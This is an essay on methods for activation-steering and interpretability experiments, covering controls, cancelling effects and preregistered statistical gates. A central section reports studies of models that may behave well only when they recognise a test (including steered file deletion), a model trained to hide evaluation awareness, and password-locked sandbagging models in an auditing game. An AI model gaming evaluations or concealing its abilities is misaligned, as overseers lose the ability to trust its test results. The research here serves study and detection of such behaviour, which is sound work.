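Steering often fails because the researcher has chosen the wrong layer or token, but two preregistered studies found that it can fail even when the researcher knows the right ones.

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) studies a very small, 25.7-million-parameter model that answers questions about cause and effect. On some questions, the model follows a misleading correlation even though the correct causal structure can be decoded from its activations. Copying activations from a matching run without this problem into the best location restored an average of 89% of the missing behaviour.

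This method only works if the researcher already has the right activations to copy, so Xun tried steering instead. A detector was supposed to turn on the steering for problems where the model needed it, but it never did in 2,400 attempts at such problems. Xun first thought the steering had failed, and learned only from the detailed records that it had never been applied. Without the detector, steering reduced the influence of the misleading correlation from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and to 0.264 at full strength, but success required 0.08 or less.

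Xun's conclusion that no linear direction at this location is enough goes too far, because the experiment tested only two steering strengths and the pull was still falling at the higher one. But steering harder might not help, because the steering also made the model less sensitive to the true causal effects.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied errors in which a model writes the wrong plus or minus sign partway through an otherwise correct calculation. They tested five models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on determinants and integrals. In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, the preference for the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting a "minus" direction there flipped between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs in held-out problems. Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped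 1 of 923 in the pooled data.

Phi-4's errors were the most consistently late (97% for determinants and 100% for integrals), but steering flipped only about 4% of its wrong minus signs on either task. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted that steering would have little effect on Phi-4 before they scored the held-out problems. About 15 of its layers contributed to the choice of sign, and the wrong sign usually led the right one by a wide margin.

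The most useful check was to steer correct answers as well. In Llama's determinant problems, steering broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction evidently removes minus signs whether or not they are mistakes. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested it only on wrong minus signs, they might have concluded that it corrected errors.

### Controls for a steering experiment

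Steering with random directions shows what any disturbance of a similar size would do, but one random direction is not enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The real direction moved it by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, so the finding held, but a smaller effect might have been indistinguishable from a general disturbance. If a researcher compares the real direction with *n* random ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). Reaching 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 random directions, or more if the researcher corrects for several tests.

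Scrambled directions test whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect without the right labels, but they can resemble the real direction too closely. Suppose four training pairs all have the difference (3, 1). Swapping the labels of one pair changes the average to (1.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as before. Swapping three reverses the average, and only swapping two cancels it out.

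In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) had this problem with Qwen3-14B. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A quarter of their 320 scrambled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four scrambled directions had a larger effect than the real direction, which was enough for the real direction to fail the preregistered comparison. All four had cosines above 0.8, so they had partly compared the real direction with near-copies of itself. Luo and colleagues kept the original verdict but recommend publishing these cosines alongside the p-value.

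Researchers should also steer with both signs. In the same study, adding the direction raised the score by 4.23 and subtracting it lowered the score by 3.90. General damage is less likely to produce opposite shifts of similar size. A one-sided result is harder to interpret, because the output may already be at a limit in the other direction.

Giving the vectors equal lengths is not enough to match the size of the edits, as Eftekharizadeh's fourth model showed. Luo and colleagues adjusted the directions until they all changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated text by about the same amount. For edits that erase or replace a value, researchers can measure the change in activations directly. They should also report how far the edit goes beyond the values that real prompts produce.

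Steering should leave some outputs unchanged, such as correct answers and replies to unrelated questions. It also helps to test steering with a different answer format. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering had a standardised effect of 4.94 with the original answer labels but an average effect of zero when the labels were reversed. Steering apparently pushed the model partly towards a particular label rather than its meaning, although the effect was similarly strong in two other answer formats.

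The last requirement is to fix the steering strength, layer, sign and output in advance, or to choose them on separate prompts. Otherwise, searching through the settings would inflate the result.

Steering can meet these demands. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), difference-of-means directions at 109 settings fixed beforehand produced an average gain of 0.124 in the intended behaviour on held-out data. Random directions of equal length, directions from scrambled labels, and directions matched for their effect on unrelated prompts all had average gains near zero. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction, but the paper explicitly does not claim that the direction is the model's unique representation of the behaviour.

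## When a null in behaviour hides something real

A researcher who stopped at every null behavioural result would miss some real effects. A prompt can influence a model in two opposite ways at once, or shift it in a way the test cannot detect. Safety testers also worry that a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test.

### Effects that cancel out

The first betting example already contained a hidden effect. Under the rule 10 − *x* + 3*y*, rain lowers the average bet by 3 through *x* and raises it by 3 through *y*.

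Psychologists study such cases with mediation analysis, which asks how much of a cause's effect on an outcome runs through something in between, called the mediator. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* distinguishes the indirect effect, which runs through the mediator, from the direct effect, which covers every other route. In the traditional linear model they add up exactly:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

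Suppose that raising the stakes in a prompt leads a model to classify the prompt as a likely test, which raises its refusal rate by 8 percentage points. It also makes the user's need look more urgent, which lowers the rate by 8 points. The two effects cancel, so a behavioural experiment finds no change in the refusal rate even though both are present.

Something similar can happen in real data. *Parents and Children During the COVID-19 Lockdown* relates parents' confidence in their parenting to a measure of their children's emotional well-being. The direct effect was −0.18 and the indirect effect was 0.20, leaving a non-significant total of 0.02. This cancellation is uncertain, however, because a simpler model without the direct effects did not fit the data significantly worse.

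Researchers disagree about whether to look for a mediator when there is no total effect. The traditional method, from a 1986 paper by Baron and Kenny with nearly 125,000 citations, requires a significant total effect first. *A cautionary note on the power of the test* describes a clear trend towards dropping this requirement. Simulations by Rucker and colleagues (2011) and others largely caused the change by showing that researchers can often detect an indirect effect when the total effect is not significant.

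However, the demand for a total effect had a purpose. If something else influences both the mediator and the outcome, the analysis can find an indirect effect that doesn't exist, and tests of the total effect are less vulnerable to this. One early critique of the demand reports that two of its reviewers wanted to drop it completely, while another wanted to keep it as protection against spurious associations.

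The same trade-off applies to language models. The researcher chooses the prompts but not the resulting activations, so other differences between the prompts can create a spurious link. Such differences may explain the link between Walsh and Barkett's direction and the wagers.

Steering avoids this problem because the researcher sets the mediator directly, but it also makes cancellation too easy to find. In the dormant pathway example, copying the rain story's position along the diagonal into a sun story raised the bet by 5. Because the two stories lead to the same bet, the remaining difference between them must lower the bet by 5. A researcher could therefore report two strong effects that cancel out, even though the weather has no effect by any route. If the later layers take a weighted sum, the same arithmetic gives an apparent cancellation for any direction that the prompts shift and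 that changes the output when steered.

Blocking one of the routes with a prompt would give better evidence. In the refusal example, the prompt could include convincing evidence that nobody is testing the model. Suspicion would then no longer rise with the stakes, so higher stakes should lower refusals by 8 points, and the explanation is wrong if they don't.

### Changes that a test cannot register

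A test can miss an effect because it collects too few observations, or because the outcome it measures can't change in the expected direction. If a model never takes a harmful action when the prompt has no warning, adding a warning can't make harmful actions rarer, however strongly the model responds to it. This is a floor effect, the opposite of the problem that Gemma-2-2B had in Zhu and colleagues' gambles.

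A threshold can also hide a change. Suppose a prompt raises the probability that a model will search the web from 5% to 40%, but the researcher records only the model's most likely action. The record will be the same with and without the prompt. In cases like these, testing harder scenarios or recording the probabilities would be a better next step than using a probe, because both still measure behaviour.

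Compensation is harder to deal with. Later layers of a network may compensate for a change in earlier ones, much as a thermostat turns up the heating on a cold day and keeps the room at 20°C. Someone who recorded only the room's temperature would conclude that the weather affects nothing in the house. An exact cancellation between unrelated routes would be a coincidence, but compensation has a mechanism that a researcher can look for and disable, just as one could switch off the heating and see whether the room gets colder.

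### When a model recognises the test

Safety tests often count harmful actions. A model that always behaves well will score zero, and so will a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is close to 1, so a score of zero should barely change anyone's estimate of how the model would behave elsewhere. For the same reason, it is not evidence of concealment.

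Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it mentioned that it might be in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to this awareness.

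The researchers therefore looked for directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and some of these had become more active on such scenarios during training. Four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered against each direction at every token.

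| Test | Mentioned testing | Misbehaved | Misbehaved after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the invented scenarios, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Only some of the directions increased misbehaviour, mostly to between 1% and 5%. Steering with ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones produced no misbehaviour.

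Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly, but not entirely, on recognising tests. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones, and no amount of steering in these experiments made the final version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehave that often. A version from earlier in training reacted more strongly to steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4, which suggests that later training also improved behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

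In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered against a direction for testing, it deleted them. This hints that the model may have recognised the test without saying so. However, the steered model also, unusually, stopped reasoning aloud about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

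The evidence has other weaknesses. The figure of 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible without wrecking the output. They matched the length of the random features to that of the chosen features, but not to that of the four directions from contrasting prompts, so those four had no comparable control. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that its directions mix awareness with ethical behaviour, although it thought this unlikely because the contrasting prompts mention nothing good or bad.

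A replication by the UK AI Security Institute supplied the missing kind of control. It used GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, that the institute built some directions from contrasts unrelated to testing. One of these, which contrasted placing a book on the bottom shelf with placing it on the top shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a direction meant to suppress awareness of testing.

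So an increase in misbehaviour after steering doesn't show that the direction represents awareness. But the details partly support Anthropic's hypothesis. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, whereas steering towards the top shelf often made GLM-5 say it was being tested, and it then committed no blackmail. This would be expected if awareness restrains the model, although steering could also have affected awareness and blackmail separately. According to Smith, the institute's researchers still believe that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but want more work before anyone relies on such results.

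### Planting the hidden behaviour

Nobody knows how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it were certain it wasn't being tested, so nobody can check whether steering gave the right answer. Researchers can solve this problem by training a model to hide something specific and then testing whether a method finds it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write type hints, which are optional labels in computer code for the kind of data a program handles, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering the model towards ordinary use reduced the type hints. This is a positive control for Anthropic's approach because it shows that steering can bring out behaviour that a model doesn't display under evaluation.

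Donnelly and colleagues planted something harder to find. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and they cite signs that this is becoming more common. The UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it brought up the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

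Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it further to stop discussing the evaluation or the symbol in its reasoning, and used the presence or absence of the symbol in its answers to label each prompt. When they told the model it was not being evaluated, it used the symbol in less than 1% of its answers. When they told it that it was being evaluated, its use of the symbol on one set of harmful requests rose from 5% to 94%.

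The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into words, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They built all of these on the original model, so none depended on the symbol's meaning. Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66, the best version of the translation method 0.72, and the best version of the question-answering model 0.63. On one set, all three did little better than guessing.

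A direction from Hua and colleagues' work scored 0.93 on a set of reasoning problems, but this apparent success turned out to be a shortcut. Every prompt in that set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. The direction did no better than guessing at the same position in the prompt on the other three sets.

Yet the same direction worked best for steering. In real conversations with a chatbot, steering towards evaluation raised the share of answers with the symbol from 15% to 38%, and steering towards ordinary use lowered it to 1%. So a direction that is almost useless for detecting when a model recognises a test may still change whether the model acts on that recognition.

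Steering was much less effective where the model's recognition was strongest. On a set of exam questions, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers, and steering towards ordinary use lowered this only to 90.6%. If misbehaviour stays at zero under steering, as it did in Anthropic's financial crimes test, the model may therefore be one that would not misbehave outside a test, or it may still recognise the test.

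The planted case differs from the one that worries safety researchers. The symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original model mentioned an exam-like question (a correlation of 0.42), but not where it mentioned suspicious intent (−0.09). Scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave probably rely more on cues of suspicious intent. Donnelly and colleagues also point out that the symbol itself expresses awareness. They consider their setting easy in several respects, but the methods still failed in it.

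A method can also fail by flagging models that conceal nothing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in a study of sandbagging, which means concealing one's true abilities. One team trained two models to perform worse unless the prompt contained a password, and prepared three others that concealed nothing but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

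After up to 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three innocent ones. Deception probes correctly pointed to a sandbagging model on many tasks, but the innocent models' odd habits also triggered them. If the study had included only sandbagging models, the probes would have looked much better.

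The team's most useful method was another behavioural test. In a second round, the team could train the models briefly, and a single correct demonstration from the same task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Even so, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked abilities may be easier to recover than abilities a model conceals for its own reasons.

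### Zero in 400 or almost a third

Whether a behavioural test finds anything can depend on details of the protocol. For example, Lindsey (2026) tested introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey told a model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, steered it with the direction for some concept, and asked whether it noticed anything and what the thought was about. In this test, the steering is part of the question, and the model's answer is the behaviour being measured.

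Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. To pass, a model had to report the injection and name the concept before its own words could have revealed the concept.

One attempt to replicate this on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, produced no successes in 400 trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used the same model and reported detection rates of up to 31.7%. The two protocols differed in several ways:

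| | Zero successes | Up to 31.7% |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Reporting an injection and naming the concept, immediately and coherently | Reporting an injection |
| Answers included | All | Coherent ones only |
| Concepts | 2 | 821 |
| Layers | 84, with further checks at 70, 90 and 100 | 20 to 90, with the best result at 30 |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 80 | 0 of 50 |

The definition of success accounts for much of the gap. In Lederman and Mahowald's own data, the best rate falls from 31.7% to 12.9% if the model must also name the concept, and their grading instructions were very lenient about which concepts counted as correct. The choice of layer explains much of the rest. At layer 70, Llama reported an injection in only 4.3% of coherent answers, and at layer 80 it named the right concept in 0.7%.

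If the true success rate were 0.7%, there would be about a 6% chance of no successes in 400 independent trials. The actual chance is higher, because many of the 400 answers were incoherent and all involved the same two concepts. The null result is therefore roughly what we would expect at those layers from the positive study's results. It also came from a compressed version of the model, which may have affected the result.

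Lederman and Mahowald excluded steering strengths at which detection did not reach 25% at any layer, so they chose the settings partly based on the results. The positive figure of 31.7% therefore shows that Llama can report injections under favourable conditions, but it is not an estimate of how often Llama does so in general.

A model can also deny an injection while still carrying an internal signal of it. When Lederman and Mahowald's models answered "no", the logit lens ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, then fell in the late layers. Injections lowered the ratio on simple unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so they weren't just making "yes" more likely on every question.

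Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar signal in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied injections by default. When they added to the prompt a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Testing only the default prompt would have missed almost all of this sensitivity.

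But it is unclear what the null was hiding. Under one of the settings that Lederman and Mahowald considered most favourable, a steered Qwen model also claimed in 29% of cases to feel that it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than either, but at many other layers the steered models were about as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that they had. Their wrong guesses about the injected concept were unrelated to the right one, and three quarters of Qwen's were "apple".

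Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual without knowing what it is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions whether this is introspection. A model might represent its own internal state, or it might just react to an irregularity and report it. The internal signal is real in either case, so its presence doesn't show which explanation is right.

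### When a look inside is legitimate

Almost any null result could conceal something, so that possibility alone can't justify an explanation based on activations. The researcher needs a reason to expect concealment that doesn't come from the null itself, and should state it before examining the activations. Anthropic had such a reason because Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept mentioning that it was being tested. There is no comparable reason to think that a model that bets the same amount in rain and sun is hiding an effect of the weather.

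The reason should also imply a direction for the effect. If awareness of a test restrains a model, suppressing that awareness should increase misbehaviour, and a decrease should count against the hypothesis. Predicting the direction matters because Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* that steering test awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models.

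Before interpreting the result, the researcher should test the method on models with something deliberately hidden in them and on models without it. Success on these tests may not carry over to ordinary models, because extra training may install a new mechanism instead of revealing one they already have, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes about introspection. But if a probe can't find planted awareness in an easy setting, its failure to find any in an ordinary model is no reassurance.

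Finally, researchers should use what they find inside the model to make a new prediction about its behaviour, then test that prediction without steering. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they could rewrite the invented scenarios until the model no longer appears to recognise them as tests, either in its answers or when asked afterwards. If its good behaviour depends on that recognition, the model should start to misbehave in some of the rewritten scenarios. If it never does, the increase to 8–9% was more likely a side effect of the steering, and the original result should stand.

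## Conditions fixed in advance

A predeclared gate is a numerical condition, written down before anyone sees the data, that a result must meet before the next stage of the study goes ahead. Researchers who start with a good reason to look inside a model can still depart from that reason once the results arrive, and a gate makes this harder.

In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) set out to test whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the same internal operation to step through numbers as it does to step through letters. Shan would run the planned experiment on the model's activations only if the model first showed that it could do such tasks reliably. The model gave the exact answer 61% of the time and met the required standard in only 11 of 36 groups of prompts, so Shan did not run the experiment. Without this condition, Shan might have tried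 to explain how the model performs a task that it often gets wrong.

### What to write down

Suppose a researcher suspects that rain in a story makes a model more willing to accept a risky bet, and plans to look for the mechanism if it does. The plan could look like this:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model accepts the bet more often after a story about rain than after one about sun |
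| Measure | The share of all answers that accept the bet, with unreadable answers counted as refusals |
| Smallest effect that matters | A rise of 10 percentage points |
| Sample size | 400 different stories per condition, with one answer each |
| Threshold for passing | The rate is higher after rain (p < 0.05), and the 90% confidence interval for the rise reaches 10 points or more |
| If the gate is passed | Test one steering direction, at one layer and strength, on new stories |
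| If it is failed (the whole interval is below 10 points) | Report that rain does not raise the rate by an amount that matters, and do not look for a mechanism |
| If it is undecided (anything else) | Report the result as inconclusive, and run a larger study before looking inside |

The outcome measure needs to be fixed as carefully as the threshold. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a plain objection such as "I don't think that's right" made the model switch to a wrong answer more often than an emotional objection did. When they also counted replies that committed to no answer, emotional objections appeared to do more damage, but the difference was not significant. A researcher who chose between these measures after seeing the results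 could have presented either kind of objection as the more damaging.

Researchers can easily forget to define an undecided outcome in advance, and without one they have to decide what an ambiguous result means after seeing it. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has a rule with three outcomes: a pass, a clean negative and a verdict for everything else. Anyone who reaches the third must state which condition prevented a decision and what would resolve it.

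*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) allows changes to the plan as long as the researchers log each one with a reason. An unlogged change voids the gate. The researchers drafted their first gate while the experiment was running, but before anyone had read any answers. That is acceptable because a gate protects against choices that depend on the results.

Outsiders can't easily check that conditions were fixed in advance. Agarwal and colleagues saved their predictions and pass marks in a dated version-control record before computing any held-out results, while Shan used a private record and acknowledges that it is not a public registration. Even a public record shows only that the conditions existed by a certain date. Fixing conditions in advance mostly helps honest researchers avoid fooling themselves, because running a small model can take minutes and a dishonest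 researcher could do the experiment first and write the conditions afterwards.

### Testing in a fixed order

Statisticians worked out the mathematics of gates largely for drug trials. A trial might measure a drug's effect on deaths, hospital stays and pain, and each extra test is another chance of a false positive. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a solution called fixed-sequence testing. Researchers order the tests beforehand and run each at the usual 5% level, stopping at the first failure.

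A study might test whether rain changes the bets, whether steering along a rain direction changes them, and whether the same steering works in a second model. If none of these effects exists and the tests are independent, running all three at the 5% level gives a 14% chance of at least one false positive. Running them in a fixed order and stopping at the first nonsignificant result keeps that chance to at most 5%.

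To see why, find the first effect on the list that doesn't exist and call it F. Every effect before F is real, so detecting one of those can't be a false positive. The tests after F take place only if the test of F succeeds. A false positive anywhere in the study therefore requires one at F:

P(any false positive) = P(the study reaches F, and the test of F succeeds) ≤ P(the test of F succeeds) ≤ 0.05

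This works for a list of any length, and the tests don't have to be independent. If they are, the chance of a false positive can be lower. For example, if only the rain effect is real and its test detects it 91% of the time, the chance of a false positive at the steering stage is 0.91 × 5%, or about 4.6%. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) extends the argument to many other procedures. Each step in these procedures has to limit errors only in cases where all earlier rejections were correct.

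The disadvantage is that one failure blocks every later test. The FDA gives the example of a trial in which the first test has p = 0.59 and the second has p = 0.001. The second result doesn't count as significant, and the FDA warns that ignoring the first would bring back the problem of multiple tests. A researcher who ignores a behavioural null and reports a successful steering experiment is doing much the same thing. The second result would have been significant under the Bonferroni method, since 0.001 is below 0.05/2, but the trial's researchers would have had to choose that method beforehand.

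The guarantee also assumes a single test at each step. Suppose the second step is a sweep of 320 steering settings, each tested at the 5% level. If rain has no effect on the bets, only about one study in 20 will reach the sweep. But if rain does affect the bets and steering does nothing, most studies will reach it, and nearly all of those will produce at least one false positive if the settings are independent. When a step contains several tests, the FDA's procedures therefore require a method that controls errors within that step.

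Even with a 5% error rate, fewer than 95% of the results that pass may be real, because that share also depends on how many of the tested effects exist. Meyer (2026), in *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes*, gives the example of a factory where only 2% of batches are defective, so three quarters of the alarms from such a test are false. Researchers who put many unlikely behaviours through a gate will have a similar problem, so they have good reason to repeat any success on new data.

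### How much data a gate needs

A gate can fail because there is no effect or because the study was too small to detect it. The usual size of a chance fluctuation in the difference between two rates is:

standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates and *n* is the number of answers per condition. Suppose the model really accepts the bet after 20% of sun stories and 30% of rain stories. With 400 stories per condition, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, and a difference has to be about twice that to be significant. The true difference of 10 points is comfortably above this, so most studies will detect it:

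| Stories per condition | Standard error | Observed difference needed for p < 0.05 | Chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.6 points | 17 points | 21% |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 12 points | 37% |
| 200 | 4.3 points | 8.5 points | 64% |
| 400 | 3.0 points | 6 points | 91% |

With 50 stories per condition, the study will miss a real 10-point rise about four times in five. Someone who began with even odds that rain raises the rate by 10 points should lower the probability to about 45% if such a study doesn't pass, and to about 9% if a study with 400 stories per condition doesn't pass. Detecting a smaller rise, from 20% to 25%, with the same reliability as the 400-story study would take about 1,500 stories per condition.

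If the researcher uses the smallest effect that matters as the threshold and requires an observed rise of at least 10 points, a true rise of exactly 10 points will fail about half the time. Using more stories does not change this, because chance is as likely to push the result below the true value as above it.

The table also assumes that the answers are independent. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* warned in advance that its confidence intervals would be too narrow because repeated runs shared the same underlying cases. If the researcher collects *m* answers to each of *k* stories, the data are worth roughly this many independent answers:

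effective number = *mk* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where ρ measures how alike the answers to the same story are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 answers to each of 20 stories and ρ = 0.1, 400 answers are worth only about 138. If the two conditions use different stories, the chance of detecting the rise then falls from 91% to about 48%. Collecting more answers to the same stories won't help much.

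### Evidence for no effect that matters

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there isn't one, even in a large study. *High Reproductive Success Despite Queuing*, a study of mating in male animals, tested eight hypotheses in order and ended the sequence at the fifth, where the result was not significant. It then stated that the null hypotheses for the last four "have to be accepted". But it had only failed to find significant evidence against the fifth null hypothesis, and it had tested the other three outside the sequence, just to look for hints of possible effects.

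No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out. The equivalence test used for heart rates can show that a difference is too small to matter, and Tomek and colleagues explain that there is a quick way to read the result. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds, both one-sided tests have succeeded at the 5% level. These are some possible results for the betting study, with bounds of 10 points in either direction:

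| Stories per condition | Bets accepted after sun and rain | 90% interval for the difference | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% and 22% | −11 to 15 points | No | Undecided |
| 400 | 20% and 21% | −4 to 6 points | No | No effect that matters |
| 400 | 20% and 30% | 5 to 15 points | Yes | Gate passed |
| 10,000 | 20% and 22% | 1 to 3 points | Yes | A real effect, but too small to matter |

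The study with 50 stories per condition could not have supported equivalence at these rates, because its interval is about 27 points wide and the equivalence range, from −10 to 10, is only 20. A researcher who wants a null result to support equivalence has to plan a large enough sample before the study begins.

Researchers also have to fix the bounds in advance, as *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends. The result in the second row fits within 10 points but not within 5, so a researcher who chose the bounds afterwards could get either verdict.

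Sometimes theory suggests a bound. Tomek and colleagues imagine a drug that halves the force of a muscle, perhaps by making it more acidic. Earlier work suggests that halving the force would take a change of about 0.3 pH units. If an equivalence test shows that the change was smaller than 0.1, acidity alone can't explain the loss of force. A researcher could use the same reasoning to rule out a proposed cause of a large shift in a model's bets if its effect is much too small.

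### Testing a gate on probes

Aamir and Bin Adil's study is the best direct test of whether a gate separates useful findings from useless ones. Their gate applied to a probe rather than to a behavioural effect, which was already clear because all eight models sometimes abandoned correct answers.

The researchers asked each model 568 trivia questions and objected to its answers in four ways, such as citing an expert or expressing disappointment, with five wordings of each. For questions on which a model gave in to some objections but not others, they computed the average difference in activations between the two outcomes. They tested this direction by leaving out one question at a time, recomputing the direction from the rest, and checking how well it ranked the replies to the omitted question.

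The gate had two conditions. The AUROC had to be at least 0.70, and it had to be more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. Seven of the eight models met the second condition, but only three met both. Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction from every layer of three models and counted how often they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on held-out questions:

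| Model | AUROC | Threshold from shuffled labels | Gate | Switches before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | Failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | Barely passed | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | Passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Removing the strongest direction prevented about a quarter of the switches. Removing the other two had no detectable effect, although their probes were statistically significant. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction affects the model's behaviour.

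Three models are too few to support much of this. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B is inconclusive because its interval includes the 4.8-point drop seen in the larger Qwen model. The two results differ by only about one standard error, so the study doesn't show that the direction that failed the gate was less important than the one that passed most clearly.

The contrast between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B is better established, at about two and a half standard errors, but both of those directions passed the gate. The contrast therefore suggests that passing is not enough, but it doesn't show that the gate rejects the right directions. The Llama model also got stuck repeating itself in 13% of replies, with or without the direction, under the software that Aamir and Bin Adil needed to remove directions. If only one of three directions works, for reasons unrelated to its AUROC, it will still have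 the highest AUROC a third of the time by chance.

The direction in Qwen2.5-14B passed with an AUROC of 0.720, and the plan required the researchers to remove it. The removal could have provided a useful fourth result, but they postponed it under a spending limit they had also set in advance. They predict that removing the direction will have no effect. They also decline to recommend a particular threshold on the basis of three models.

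Aamir and Bin Adil's positive control was too easy to establish that a failed gate reflects a real absence, though they take it as evidence of this. The same method perfectly separated conversations with an objection from those without one in all eight models, but the objection is stated in the prompt. The control therefore shows that the software works, not that the method could detect something as subtle as a model's tendency to give in.

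The gate may also have let through information about the wording of the objections. Whenever a model gave in to one objection to a question and resisted another, the two objections were of different types, so a direction could score well partly by distinguishing the types. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer beat their own shuffled-label thresholds, although Aamir and Bin Adil argue that heads this early can't yet represent whether the model will give in. The researchers later computed a separate direction for each type of objection and found that all of them were broadly similar. This makes it less likely that the main direction tracks only wording, but they added the check after seeing the data.

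### Gates that a guess can pass

A threshold is informative only if results without the property in question would usually fail to meet it. The placebo-controlled method PoPE builds this requirement into the gate. İşcan (2026) applied PoPE to small code-writing models in *Form, Not Content?*. Developers often show a model the error its program produced and ask it to try again, and İşcan tested whether the content of the error helps or whether any prompt of the same form would work as well.

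İşcan tested the real error information on 40 difficult problems, with four attempts at each, and required it to pass two gates. The signal gate required a lead of three problems over a baseline without the intervention, and the content gate required a lead of five over each placebo. The placebos kept the form of the prompt but removed the error information or replaced it with errors from other problems. A second experiment trained the error information into the model's weights and required a lead of four over both the baseline and a placebo.

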